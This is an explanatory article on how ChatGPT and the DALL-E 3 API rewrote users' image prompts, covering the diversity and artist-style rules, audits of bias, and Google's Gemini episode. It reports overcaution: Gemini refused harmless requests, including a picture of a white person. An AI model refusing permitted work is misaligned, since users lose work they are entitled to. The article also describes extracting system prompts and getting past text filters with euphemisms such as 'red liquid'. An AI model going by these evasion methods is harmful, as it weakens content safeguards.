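Small error rates also add up. If a model follows each rule 98 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it follows all of 20 rules about 67 per cent of the time, and all of 50 rules about 36 per cent. In practice, reliability per rule also falls as rules are added. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who asked 20 models to include between 10 and 500 keywords in their answers. The strongest models' performance held steady up to a point and then declined more sharply.

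The point at which adding instructions reduces compliance varies with the model and the kind of rule. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), nearly all the models complied noticeably less once a prompt contained more than 15 constraints. Claude and Gemini models also tended to follow later constraints better than earlier ones.

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that three models followed formatting rules 2 to 21 per cent less often when they had to solve a problem at the same time. Emphasising the rule and repeating it at the end of the prompt brought compliance back to between 90 and 100 per cent, but did not work reliably when there were several rules. Claude Code's reminders during a session may serve the same purpose.

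These experiments probably exaggerate the problem for coding agents. In most of them, every rule applies to the same short answer, whereas many rules in a coding prompt apply only in certain situations. Claude doesn't have to think about commits while reading a file, for example. But a coding session can last for hours, which leaves the original rules far behind the latest tool result in the context.

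Program code can check whether an agent follows an important rule. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in a project's instruction file into automatic checks outside the model. Agents followed the rules 88.3 per cent of the time with these checks, compared with 67.0 per cent when the same rules were only in the prompt.

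## How ChatGPT rewrote image requests for DALL-E 3

OpenAI added the image model DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT in October 2023. Unlike a search engine or file editor, which carries out the call it receives, DALL-E 3 was a second AI model that had to interpret the words it received. GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT, turned users' requests into new descriptions for DALL-E 3. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a report on the model's risks, the company tuned the system so that GPT-4 would expand vague requests with details that made a more compelling picture.

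### One pelican, four descriptions

Willison (2023), in *Now add a walrus*, tried the feature that month with an eleven-word request: "A super posh pelican with a monocle watching the Monaco F1". ChatGPT returned four pictures. Clicking on a picture showed the text that DALL-E 3 had received for it, and each text had 38 to 40 words:

| Type of image | The pelican | The race | Added scenery |
|---|---|---|---|
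| Photo | "Refined", with a shiny gold monocle | In the background | A railing, yachts in the harbour |
| Illustration | "Sophisticated", with a crystal clear monocle | The pelican observes it | The Mediterranean, luxurious yachts |
| Watercolour | "Posh", with groomed feathers and a delicate monocle | Behind the pelican | A shimmering sea |
| Vector image | "Elegant", with a classy monocle | Behind the pelican | Yachts in nearby waters |

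Yachts are a sensible guess for Monaco, but only the illustration text shows the pelican watching the race, as Willison had asked. The other three put the race behind the pelican. DALL-E 3 could not correct this because it never received the original request.

The extracted prompt for this version of ChatGPT explains the mix of styles. Unless the user asked for a particular number of pictures, ChatGPT was to write four descriptions that were as diverse as possible. Each had to begin with the type of image, and at least one or two were supposed to be photos. The same list covered the diversity of people in pictures, artists' styles and the names of real people. Dustin Miller had shared a copy of this prompt, and Willison extracted it independently.

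ChatGPT also had to rewrite follow-up requests. DALL-E 3 had no record of the first image, so when Willison asked for "More like the first one please", ChatGPT wrote four new descriptions of photos, with an aristocratic, a regal, a distinguished and a chic pelican. When he asked for a walrus, ChatGPT added one to every description. One of the pictures showed a single creature with tusks, feathers and a monocle. Its description clearly included two animals, so the mistake was DALL-E 3's, not ChatGPT's.

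### What the tool call contained

Willison also recorded the data passing between the browser and ChatGPT. By then the pelican and walrus had become Muppets, and the request was to add bow ties to both characters in one particular picture, which Willison identified by its seed. A seed is the number from which an image model starts its random process. ChatGPT sent a call to a function named dalle.text2im, with three fields:

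| Field | Content of this call | What the tool definition allowed |
|---|---|---|
| prompts | One description of the Muppet scene, with bow ties | Up to four descriptions |
| size | 1024x1024 | Square, wide or tall |
| seeds | 1379049893 | Optional, for changing an earlier picture |

The definition had no field for the user's message or the rest of the conversation. GPT-4 had copied the earlier description and added only the two bow ties. The new picture closely resembled the old one, although the boats had moved slightly and a top hat had appeared. The resemblance surprised Willison, who had expected even a tiny change in the text to produce a very different picture, regardless of the seed.

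Once the pictures were ready, ChatGPT received a message that the user could already see them, with an instruction in capital letters not to list the descriptions. Its system prompt also included an instruction to summarise the descriptions in plain text, which ChatGPT could do without listing them. OpenAI was probably trying to avoid repetition more than to keep the descriptions secret, since anyone could click on a picture and read its description.

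### Rewriting among the other safeguards

OpenAI also used rewriting to enforce its content rules, for example by replacing a brand-name product with a generic one. It was one of several safeguards in the system card:

- **Training data.** OpenAI filtered the most explicit sexual and violent pictures, and some hate symbols, out of the images it used to train DALL-E 3.
- **Refusals.** ChatGPT could decline to write a description at all.
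- **Input classifiers.** Separate programs checked the messages between the user and ChatGPT for violations of OpenAI's policies.
- **Blocklists.** OpenAI kept lists of forbidden text in various categories.
- **Rewriting.** GPT-4 changed the request to comply with the rules.
- **Output classifiers.** Other programs examined the finished picture and could block it.

Refusals and rewriting depended on GPT-4 following its training and instructions, but the classifiers and blocklists ran regardless of what GPT-4 wrote. OpenAI needed to check the picture as well as the text because users could get around text checks, for instance by asking for "red liquid" instead of blood. If a classifier flagged a picture as too sexual, the system could resubmit the same description to DALL-E 3 with a setting that steered the image away from whatever had triggered the classifier.

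In one test of these layers, OpenAI used 500 requests from an early trial that were likely to produce pictures of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8 per cent of them, and the image component, which included the output classifier, refused another 29.0 per cent. About 0.7 per cent produced a picture of a public figure, and the remaining 36.5 per cent or so produced pictures without one. Rewriting presumably accounts for part of that last group, but the figures don't separate those cases from requests that wouldn't have produced a public figure even without rewriting.

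### A separate rewriter in the API

By November 2023, developers could send prompts to DALL-E 3 through the API, without ChatGPT. GPT-4 rewrote these prompts too, and developers couldn't turn this off. In an example from OpenAI's *What's new with DALL·E 3?* (2023), a seven-word request for a grid of tessellated cubes became a 54-word description. The description said the cubes were carefully "painted" and also that the image was "digitally rendered".

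Microsoft, which sold access to the same model, described the API's rewriter as a language model with its own system message on safety and quality. In the example in Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a six-word request for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline grew to 86 words and gained a sunset, parks, Puget Sound and Mount Rainier. The two routes to DALL-E 3 differed in several ways:

| | ChatGPT | API |
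|---|---|---|
| What GPT-4 had to work from | The conversation | A single prompt |
| Pictures per request | Up to four | One |
| Where the new text appeared | Behind each picture, after a click | In a field called revised_prompt |
| How to influence the rewriting | Ask ChatGPT for changes | Add an instruction to the prompt |

Image requests in ChatGPT apparently went through only one rewriting step, ChatGPT's own. OpenAI had tested a second step that brought the descriptions closer to its guidelines, but launched without it, citing speed and the user's experience among its reasons.

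Some developers discovered by accident that the API rewrote their prompts. According to the forum post *For Dalle-3 API users. Automatic prompt modification is a deep rabbit hole!*, one asked for "images of ducks" and found a serene setting in the revised prompt. Another post, *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, quotes OpenAI's documentation, which suggested that developers work around the rewriting by starting a prompt with the claim that they needed to test the tool with extremely simple prompts, and telling it to add no detail.

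The workaround was an instruction to a model, so its exact wording mattered. In *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a developer reported trying two suggested wordings, one of which kept the prompt unchanged. When the developer used the other, which stated that the prompt already had full detail, the model still rewrote a request for an acrylic painting of a sunflower with bees, comparing the leaves to knights guarding a castle.

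A set of rewriting instructions from OpenAI may also have appeared on a slide at a 2024 talk by its staff. *Prompt upscaling image text prompt on chatgpt by gpt* gives a version that a forum user transcribed from a screenshot with GPT-4o's help, so individual words may be wrong. The instructions tell a model to make short requests "extremely detailed and descriptive", in 15 to 80 words. In one example, a request for a man holding a sword becomes a description of a pale figure with long white hair, holding a glowing sword in a dark forest. The instructions also say that when the user asks for a change, the model should rework the description and not just lengthen it. ChatGPT's extracted tool definition contains this rule in almost the same words, which makes the transcription more believable but doesn't show which product, if any, used the text.

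### What rewriting cost in a copying task

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) measured how the API's rewriting affected people who knew exactly what picture they wanted. They registered their hypotheses and planned analyses, then ran the experiment online in December 2023. The results cover 1,893 participants.

Each participant saw one of 15 target pictures, such as an architectural photograph or a graphic design, and had at least ten attempts to reproduce it with prompts. Participants earned $4, plus an $8 bonus if their best picture ranked in the top fifth. The researchers randomly assigned them to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with its usual rewriting, or DALL-E 3 with the rewriting largely suppressed. Participants didn't know that GPT-4 might be changing their words.

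To score the pictures, the researchers used CLIP, a neural network that converts an image into a long list of numbers. Images with similar content and appearance get similar lists. If each list is an arrow in space, the score is the cosine of the angle between the arrow for the new picture (a) and the arrow for the target (b):

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose the lists had only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3). Multiplying them position by position and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24. Both arrows have a length of 5, so the score is 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Two identical lists would score 1. The same prompt gives a different picture each time, so the researchers generated ten pictures for every prompt and averaged the scores.

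| Version | Average gain over DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, rewriting largely suppressed | 0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 with rewriting | 0.0069 |
| Difference | 0.0095 |

Rewriting removed 0.0095 of the 0.0164 improvement that DALL-E 3 brought, or 58 per cent. This does not mean that the pictures resembled their targets 58 per cent less, because the percentage is a share of the improvement only. The whole improvement was about 0.19 standard deviations, which is small compared with the ordinary variation between pictures.

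The researchers give a 95 per cent interval of 40 to 76 per cent for the loss, but the uncertainty may be greater than that. The gain with rewriting was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), which implies a range from almost zero to about 0.0135 for the gain.

When the researchers read the rewritten prompts, they found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. A rewriter designed to embellish makes it harder to copy a target image. Suppose the target is a photograph of a white mug on a bare desk, and the participant asks for a white mug on a wooden desk. GPT-4 can't see the target, so if it adds steam, morning light and a notebook, each addition will probably make the match worse, though someone who wants a nice picture for a blog might like all three. The participant also can't tell where the notebook came from, and the next attempt may replace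 it with a vase.

Longer prompts don't necessarily give worse copies. People who used DALL-E 3 without the full rewriting wrote prompts 24 per cent longer than people who used DALL-E 2. When Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3, the better model alone raised the score by 0.0084. The way people had learned to write for DALL-E 3 added another 0.0079. The analysis doesn't show which changes to the prompts helped, so the extra length may not have been the reason. But participants could see the target and describe it, whereas GPT-4 had to guess what it contained.

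In the suppressed condition, the researchers put a hidden message in front of each prompt telling GPT-4 to leave the text unchanged, but GPT-4 still altered some prompts. The loss would probably have been larger if they had been able to turn rewriting off entirely.

Random assignment and a shared image model make this strong evidence that rewriting caused the difference. But the evidence applies to the API, whereas ChatGPT users could read the descriptions and ask for corrections. The experiment didn't test whether people preferred the pictures made from rewritten prompts. Jahani and colleagues conclude only that automatic rewriting can do harm when its aims differ from the user's, not that it is bad in general.

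### From GPT-4o to Images 2.6

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 as ChatGPT's default image generator with one built into GPT-4o, its chat model at the time. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) says the model could use the text and pictures already in the chat, including images the user had uploaded. DALL-E 3 had received only a few dozen words. A user could now refer to "the first one" without ChatGPT having to write a new description of that picture. OpenAI continued to check both the input text and the output images, and kept DALL-E available as a separate option in ChatGPT.

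OpenAI's developer documentation from 2026 still describes two models. The tool page *Image generation* says that a chat model such as GPT-5.5 decides when to call the tool and "will automatically revise your prompt" before a GPT Image model, which always makes the picture, receives it. A single model that read the conversation and drew the picture itself shouldn't need the request rewritten.

The example there is a request for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf". The revised version puts the scarf on the otter, although the request could also mean that the cat is wearing it, and adds that both animals are cute and friendly. The rewrite is much lighter than in the Seattle example, but it still removes an ambiguity in the user's request.

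A later guide, also called *Image generation*, pairs GPT-6 Astra with GPT-Image-2.5. Developers can also choose an image model directly through a separate API for single pictures.

OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's image model several times since GPT-4o. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI releases new image model*, reported a new flagship in December 2025. Developers knew it as gpt-image-1.5, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. OpenAI published *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026) on 21 April and *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) on 8 September. The newest announcement, *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), came on 4 November and covers ChatGPT, Codex and the API, so ChatGPT uses Images 2.6 in December 2026. Developers can no longer use DALL-E 3, which Microsoft retired in March 2026 and OpenAI's *DALL·E 3* page lists as shut down.

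ChatGPT probably still rewrites image requests, since OpenAI builds the same step into the tool it offers developers. This is less certain, though, because the documentation on revised prompts describes the API, and the app could pass the conversation to the image model in some other way. Someone could check as Willison did in 2023, by recording the traffic from a ChatGPT session and looking for a description that the user didn't write. The recording might not show the rewriting if it happens entirely on OpenAI's servers.

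## The instruction to diversify people in images

Before launching DALL-E 3, OpenAI gave an early version to a small group of users and studied the pictures they made. Most of the people in them were white, young and female. To correct this without retraining the image model, OpenAI changed the instructions ChatGPT used to rewrite requests, so that the descriptions would specify a wider range of people. OpenAI calls this "grounding" a request.

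The method works because an image model will usually draw the gender and descent given in a description. If a request mentions only "a veterinarian", the model draws whatever kind of person its training made most likely. One of OpenAI's examples shows why it helps to describe every person in a scene. The description of a small concert gave the guitarist's descent but not the violinist's. When the guitarist was "Asian", the violinist tended to look Asian too, but the word "African" had no such effect.

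### Hidden words in DALL-E 2

OpenAI had tried something similar a year earlier. In July 2022 it announced a technique for requests that described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, users were then 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI didn't give the starting rate, so the size of the absolute improvement is unknown. It also didn't explain how the technique worked.

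Outsiders worked out within a day that the system was adding words to requests. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes how the Twitter user Andy Baio gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished request "a sign that spells". The pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". A word added to the end of the request would complete the sentence and so appear on the sign. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research got similar results, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. One request for a person holding a sign produced a Black woman with a sign that read "BLACK".

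Offert and Phan object that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user". They argue that the added words hid the model's preference for white people without removing it. This describes the technique fairly, but it also applies to every other detail that a rewriter adds. The secrecy was easier to criticise than the method, although ChatGPT users could click on a DALL-E 3 picture and read the description used to generate it.

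### The wording of the rule

The October 2023 prompt that Willison extracted required ChatGPT to include "DESCENT and GENDER for EACH person using direct terms" and to specify these attributes briefly, as physical features. ChatGPT could use "various" or "diverse" only for groups of more than three people. It could not change the number of people, memes or the origins of fictional characters.

OpenAI wanted the choices to be "grounded in reality" and said, for example, that people in one occupation should not all have the same gender or race. It singled out requests that mentioned occupations as a traditional source of bias.

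Derek Leben obtained a later version, dated 16 December 2023, which appears in an essay by Conitzer and Leben for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. It banned the words "various" and "diverse" altogether. It also told ChatGPT to use all possible descents "with EQUAL probability", a line missing from Willison's excerpts. OpenAI gave six examples of descents: Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White.

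Suppose a user asks for four pictures of a doctor, with one person in each, and ChatGPT picks each person's descent at random from six equally likely options. Any given descent has a 5/6 chance of being absent from one picture, and a (5/6)⁴ chance, or about 48 per cent, of being absent from all four. If white were one of the six options, nearly half of such sets would include no white person.

OpenAI's list includes white people twice, as "Caucasian" and "White". If ChatGPT chose among only those six entries with equal probability, the chance of a set of four people without a white person would be (4/6)⁴, or about 20 per cent. But the six were only examples, and sets without a white person would be more common if ChatGPT also used other descents. A user who received such a set might suspect deliberate exclusion, although choosing with equal probability would regularly produce one.

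The line can also conflict with the instruction to be grounded in reality. If ChatGPT gave every descent an equal chance in a picture of a Norwegian village council, the result would be diverse but not realistic. The excerpts don't specify which instruction takes priority.

The ban on "diverse" is easier to understand, because an image model can draw a Hispanic man but no single person looks diverse. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* gives the example of a request for "a group of rich people" that became a long description of a diverse group. Slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures from that request showed a variety of skin tones.

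### How well the rule worked

OpenAI tested the new instructions with and without a second language model that revised ChatGPT's descriptions. It scored each combination on how closely the descriptions matched the behaviour it wanted:

| ChatGPT's instructions | No second model | GPT-4 as second model | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 as second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned for diversity | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

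OpenAI launched without the second model, with a score of 64.0, only 3.2 points higher than under the old instructions. Adding a second model raised the score by more than 10 points even with the old instructions, possibly because that model had a single job, whereas ChatGPT had to follow a long list of rules while also talking to the user.

The scores combine accuracy on several tasks, so a score of 64.0 does not mean that 64 per cent of pictures were diverse. OpenAI warns that the scores are meaningful only relative to one another. The tests checked whether ChatGPT added gender and race where it should, and how it distributed them. They measured the text more than the pictures, and OpenAI didn't publish the demographics of DALL-E 3's pictures before and after the change.

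OpenAI was open about the instruction's failures. In one case, ChatGPT rewrote a request for an image of tiny potato kings in a palace made of potatoes, adding a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. The request had included no humans, and ChatGPT was supposed to adjust only human descriptions.

In another example, OpenAI made two pictures of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, from descriptions that were identical except for the word "Japanese". The word changed the man's ethnicity, as intended, but also the blurred scenery behind him. DALL-E 3 had apparently learned to associate the word with places as well as faces. A user who wanted a particular park might get a different one because of a word that somebody else had added.

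### Audits after the rule disappeared

By January 2024 the rule was no longer in ChatGPT's prompt. Conitzer noticed this about a month after Leben's extraction and saw the effect in pictures of scientists and basketball players. The essay gives no firm explanation for the removal. OpenAI had acknowledged that rewriting could change a request's meaning or conflict with what the user wanted, so it may have decided that the drawbacks were too great.

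The separate rewriter in the API remained in operation. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, used the API to generate 50 pictures for each of 30 professions. They did this while Google had switched off pictures of people in its Gemini assistant, and therefore after ChatGPT had lost its diversity rule. DALL-E 3 showed more women than men in 28 of the 30 professions. Women made up 82 per cent of its surgeons and 78 per cent of its chief executives. Two versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, showed almost no women in either role.

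This may be because the API's rewriter had an instruction similar to ChatGPT's old rule on descent and gender. It changed "A Doctor" to a medical professional who was "South Asian in descent and a woman by gender", which closely resembles the wording of that rule. When Hammad and Sowah added a request not to modify the prompt, the rewriter still changed the doctor to a Middle Eastern man in his forties.

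The audit covers only gender, which the researchers judged by eye. Some of its percentages, such as 73 per cent women among pilots, are impossible with exactly 50 pictures, so a few sets must have had more or fewer than planned. More importantly, Hammad and Sowah didn't run DALL-E 3 without prompt rewriting or count the genders in the rewritten prompts. OpenAI's early DALL-E 3 pictures had been mostly of women, so the image model could have contributed to the result. Counting how often the rewriter wrote "woman" would help to separate its effect from the image model's.

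A smaller test also casts doubt on whether the API's rewriter spread its choices evenly. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) asked five image models for people in five occupations, with ten pictures for each combination. With neutral requests, DALL-E 3 showed Asian people in 80 per cent of the pictures of chief executives and in all the pictures of nurses. (The percentages leave out people whom the researchers didn't class as Asian, Black or white.) A rewriter that gave many descents equal chances would be very unlikely to produce these results, so the API's rewriter either had no instruction to do this or didn't follow it.

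Raza and colleagues then added an explicit request for diversity. The results differed greatly between models. DALL-E 3's images of chief executives became more racially varied, but the share of women rose from 70 to 100 per cent. An instruction to diversify can replace one default with another, as it did with xAI's Grok-2, which went from depicting no female chief executives to depicting only female ones. Ten pictures per combination are too few for precise estimates, but changes that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

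Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, sent the same requests to Stable Diffusion 3.5 with and without rewriting by a language model, a comparison that the DALL-E 3 audits lack. For job requests, the share of non-white people rose from 25 per cent to about 55 per cent with three of the four language models tested, and to 47.5 per cent with the fourth. Without rewriting, 12 sets of four pictures showed only men or only women. Rewriting greatly reduced that number, and it worked best when the language models specified visible features instead of writing "diverse". Since the image model stayed the same, the added text must have caused most of the change. But the language models had instructions to counter bias, so the study tests the method in general and not OpenAI's version.

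### When rewriting adds a stereotype

A rewriter can also make the people in images more stereotypical. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked DALL-E 3 for images of people from 206 countries doing five everyday things, such as jogging or drinking coffee. The requests already gave the nationality, so the rewriter didn't need to add a descent, but it added other details. For a Saudi couple cooking at home, it specified traditional Saudi clothes, a traditional dish and geometric patterns in the kitchen.

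The word "traditional" appeared in 88 per cent of the rewritten requests about cooking, 32 per cent of those about coffee and 1 per cent of those about working on a laptop. It appeared in 50.3 per cent of the prompts behind pictures with traditional clothing and 16.6 per cent of those behind pictures without it.

This doesn't prove that the word caused the traditional clothing. In the Saudi example it described both the clothes and the food, and a word count doesn't distinguish between these uses. Cooking requests may also have led to traditional clothing for other reasons. Nearly half of the pictures with traditional clothing came from prompts that didn't contain the word.

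Alsudais ran the same requests through Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Traditional clothing appeared in 26 per cent of its pictures, compared with 31 per cent of DALL-E 3's. Gemini's joggers and footballers wore impractical clothes slightly more often than DALL-E 3's. Google's API didn't show whether Gemini had rewritten the requests too, but the similar results make it likely that the image models had learned much of the stereotype in training.

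### Gemini in February 2024

Google gave Gemini the ability to generate images of people in early February 2024 and paused the feature about three weeks later (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Users had posted generated historical scenes with people who could not have been there, including a female pope, a Black founding father of the United States and Black German soldiers in the Second World War.

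Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* reports that when reporters asked Gemini for a picture of a white person, it refused on the grounds that this would reinforce stereotypes.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), which describes two mistakes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity, but it had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Over time, the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

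Raghavan doesn't mention prompt rewriting, but outsiders have suggested it. In Anchorage Daily News' *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024), Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics work, suggests two possible mechanisms. Google might have added words to requests, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or Gemini might have generated more pictures than it displayed and favoured those of people with darker skin. Google declined to answer the reporters' questions. Another press report in the AI Incident Database compares Gemini to DALL-E 2 and concludes that it "seems to" insert terms such as "South Asian".

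Rewriting requests is a plausible explanation, since OpenAI had done it twice. Raghavan's word "tuning" could refer to training, but it could equally refer to rewriting, because OpenAI's table uses "tuned" for a change to a system prompt. Outsiders also had evidence like Baio's signs. In an example that circulated online, an unfinished request for a medieval English king "with a sign that says" gained the words "black african" before the picture was made. That makes rewriting likely, although Google's account doesn't confirm it. The refusals need a separate explanation, because adding a word to a request doesn't make a model decline it.

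OpenAI can't have removed its rule in response to Gemini's troubles, because the rule had already disappeared from ChatGPT's prompt by January.

When Peinl tested rewriting on five requests based on the viral Gemini posts, historically wrong pictures were possible but not very likely, even without carefully optimised instructions. Unlike a program that adds random words to every request, a language model can usually take into account that the founding fathers were white men, if its instructions allow exceptions.

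### Four possible targets

Anyone who corrects an image model has to decide what the correct mix of people would be. Conitzer and Leben lay out four answers for pictures of American doctors. Black people make up about 14 per cent of the US population but 6 per cent of its doctors, and the census has five official racial groups. The last column below gives the chance that four one-person pictures include at least one Black doctor:

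| Target | Share of Black doctors | Chance of at least one in four pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for every group | 20% | 59% |
| Share of the population | 14% | 45% |
| Share of actual doctors | 6% | 22% |
| No correction | Perhaps below 6% | Perhaps below 22% |

In December 2023, OpenAI chose to give each group an equal chance of appearing in images. This can be a way to make up for past unfairness, and it is the simplest target to write into a prompt because the model needs no statistics. But it can make a group that is 1 per cent of the population 20 per cent of the people in pictures, which users may find suspicious.

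The second target shows the world as it arguably ought to be, with every group equally likely to enter the profession, while the third shows the world as it is. Conitzer and Leben consider these two the best candidates. The third is the most accurate, so it also repeats existing inequality. For example, under this target, a child who saw only four pictures of doctors would usually see no Black doctor.

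The argument for no correction is that people can then see the bias and argue about it. But an image model may exaggerate the inequality in its training data, so its uncorrected pictures could be less accurate and less equal than the third target.

The best answer may depend on the subject. Peinl notes that women were more than half of Germany's doctors from 2022, but fewer than 3 per cent of its professional firefighters. A rewriter can't match 3 per cent in a set of four pictures, because one woman already makes 25 per cent. Peinl also argues that a rewriter shouldn't raise the share of women or minorities in pictures of criminals above their actual share. A company that followed this advice would set different targets for flattering and unflattering subjects.

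Every target except the last also requires a list of groups. Conitzer and Leben point out that many people of Middle Eastern descent object to the US census counting them as white, and ask whether the list should also cover age, disability and religion. The developer also has to choose which population to use. OpenAI admitted that its choices might not match the make-up of "every, or even any" culture or region.

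One solution is to match the people in images to the user's location. Meta's image model Emu apparently did something like this in WhatsApp. When Hammad and Sowah used a Pakistani phone number to request pictures of a politician, 86 per cent of the pictures contained a Pakistani flag. When they used a Ghanaian number, the flag was Ghanaian. Meta hasn't confirmed that it uses phone numbers to tailor images. Matching by location would suit many users, but a user in Accra who wanted a picture of an American senator would have to specify the nationality.

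### From the prompt to the model

OpenAI measured the results again when it replaced DALL-E 3 with GPT-4o's built-in image generator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the two on requests that leave gender and race open, such as "a doctor". For pictures of individuals, and for a separate test of historical accuracy, it reports:

| | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
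| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
| Requests that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Requests that gave more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |
| Pictures with the expected people, where history or the request implies them | 92% | 97% |

GPT-4o did better on every line, but its improvement on gender was small. OpenAI also calculated Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the pictures are divided between categories. If p is the share of men and q the share of women, the entropy is −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q). It is 1 for an even split and 0 if everyone is the same gender. A set of 19 men and one woman scores 0.29.

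GPT-4o's score for gender was 0.27. If every request had produced 79 per cent men, the score would have been about 0.74. OpenAI therefore seems to have averaged the scores of individual requests, and most requests seem to have produced nearly all men or nearly all women. The women, 21 per cent of the people shown, probably appeared mainly in certain roles, so a user who asked for one role would often have seen no variety.

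The figures for DALL-E 3 are surprising because OpenAI found in 2023 that its pictures mostly showed women, and an audit found that women outnumbered men in 28 professions. The text given to the image model may explain much of the difference. OpenAI reached DALL-E 3 through a tool call in this test, so a chat model presumably wrote the descriptions, and ChatGPT's diversity rule had been gone for over a year. The requests also differed, since the early users had chosen their own subjects. OpenAI didn't publish the instructions it used, so the rule's absence is only a likely cause. Still, the figures for "DALL-E 3" reflect both the image model and whatever wrote its prompts.

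The last line of the table comes from a test with requests such as "The founding fathers", where variety would be a mistake. Willison thought Gemini's missteps had inspired the test. GPT-4o improved on it while also showing a wider range of people elsewhere, so a company doesn't have to give up historical accuracy to get more variety.

OpenAI planned to reduce the remaining bias by adding more diverse examples to the later stages of training. If it did so, the choice of who appears in a picture moved from written instructions, which outsiders could extract, into the model itself. Outsiders can detect it there only by generating many pictures and counting who appears in them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a later model, reports how often the safeguards blocked sexual, violent and other forbidden pictures, but gives no figures for gender, race or skin tone.

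## Instructions about artists' styles, real people and characters

The step that rewrote image requests to add gender and descent also removed names. In the same extracted prompts, OpenAI told ChatGPT how to handle requests that named an artist, a public figure, a private individual or a copyrighted character. Under most of these rules, the user still got a picture, but it differed slightly from the request.

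### Replacing Picasso's name

In the October 2023 prompt that Willison extracted, OpenAI barred images in the style of artists whose last work was less than 100 years old, and gave Picasso and Kahlo as examples. ChatGPT was to say "I can't reference this artist" but still write the description, replacing the artist's name with three adjectives for key aspects of the style and adding an artistic movement or era and the artist's main medium.

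If a user asks for "my dog asleep on a sofa, in the style of Picasso", ChatGPT has to recognise the name and recall that Picasso, who died in 1973, worked within the last 100 years. It might then choose "fragmented", "angular" and "bold" as the adjectives, Cubism as the movement and oil paint as the medium, and send DALL-E 3 a prompt like "Oil painting of a dog asleep on a sofa, in a fragmented, angular and bold Cubist style". If the user had named Van Gogh, ChatGPT could have included his name in the prompt.

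ChatGPT also has to decide which of Picasso's styles the user meant. He painted in several over more than seventy years, so a user who had the melancholy Blue Period in mind would be disappointed by a Cubist picture of a dog. The description also fits Georges Braque, who developed Cubism with Picasso.

The October prompt contained a second rule on the same subject that was inconsistent with the first. In a passage mainly about real people, OpenAI told ChatGPT to replace the name of any "creative professional or studio" with a description of their style, with no exception for Van Gogh. In the next sentence, OpenAI told it not to refer to the artist's or studio's style, which presumably meant not to write "in the style of". By February 2024, OpenAI had a single rule for artists, creative professionals and studios.

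### Three cut-offs

OpenAI announced a narrower restriction than the one it gave ChatGPT. The DALL-E 3 system card, also from October 2023, says that requests for images in the style of a living artist are refused, and describes a blocklist of living artists' names. The prompt also covered many dead artists. In the version of 15 February 2024, which Conitzer and Leben quote, a fixed date had replaced the 100 years. ChatGPT could name only artists whose latest work was from before 1912, and Goya had replaced Klimt among the examples of permitted artists.

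| Artist | Died | Announced refusal | Prompt of October 2023 | Prompt of February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goya | 1828 | Doesn't apply | Name allowed | Name allowed |
| Van Gogh | 1890 | Doesn't apply | Name allowed | Name allowed |
| Klimt | 1918 | Doesn't apply | Name allowed | Name replaced |
| Kahlo | 1954 | Doesn't apply | Name replaced | Name replaced |
| Picasso | 1973 | Doesn't apply | Name replaced | Name replaced |
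| A living painter | – | Request refused | Name replaced | Name replaced |

The outcomes also differ, as the last row shows. A user who named a living painter got no picture under the announced policy, but got a picture made without using the name under the prompt.

OpenAI gave a reason only for refusing to copy living artists' styles. It said that pictures resembling an artist's work had "raised important questions and concerns within the creative community". It did not explain the 100-year cutoff or the 1912 cutoff. Conitzer and Leben infer from the February rules and the copyright suits against OpenAI that the company wanted to avoid legal trouble. Willison thought the October rule was meant to stop the model from obviously recreating living artists' work, but that doesn't explain why the rule also covered Kahlo, who died in 1954.

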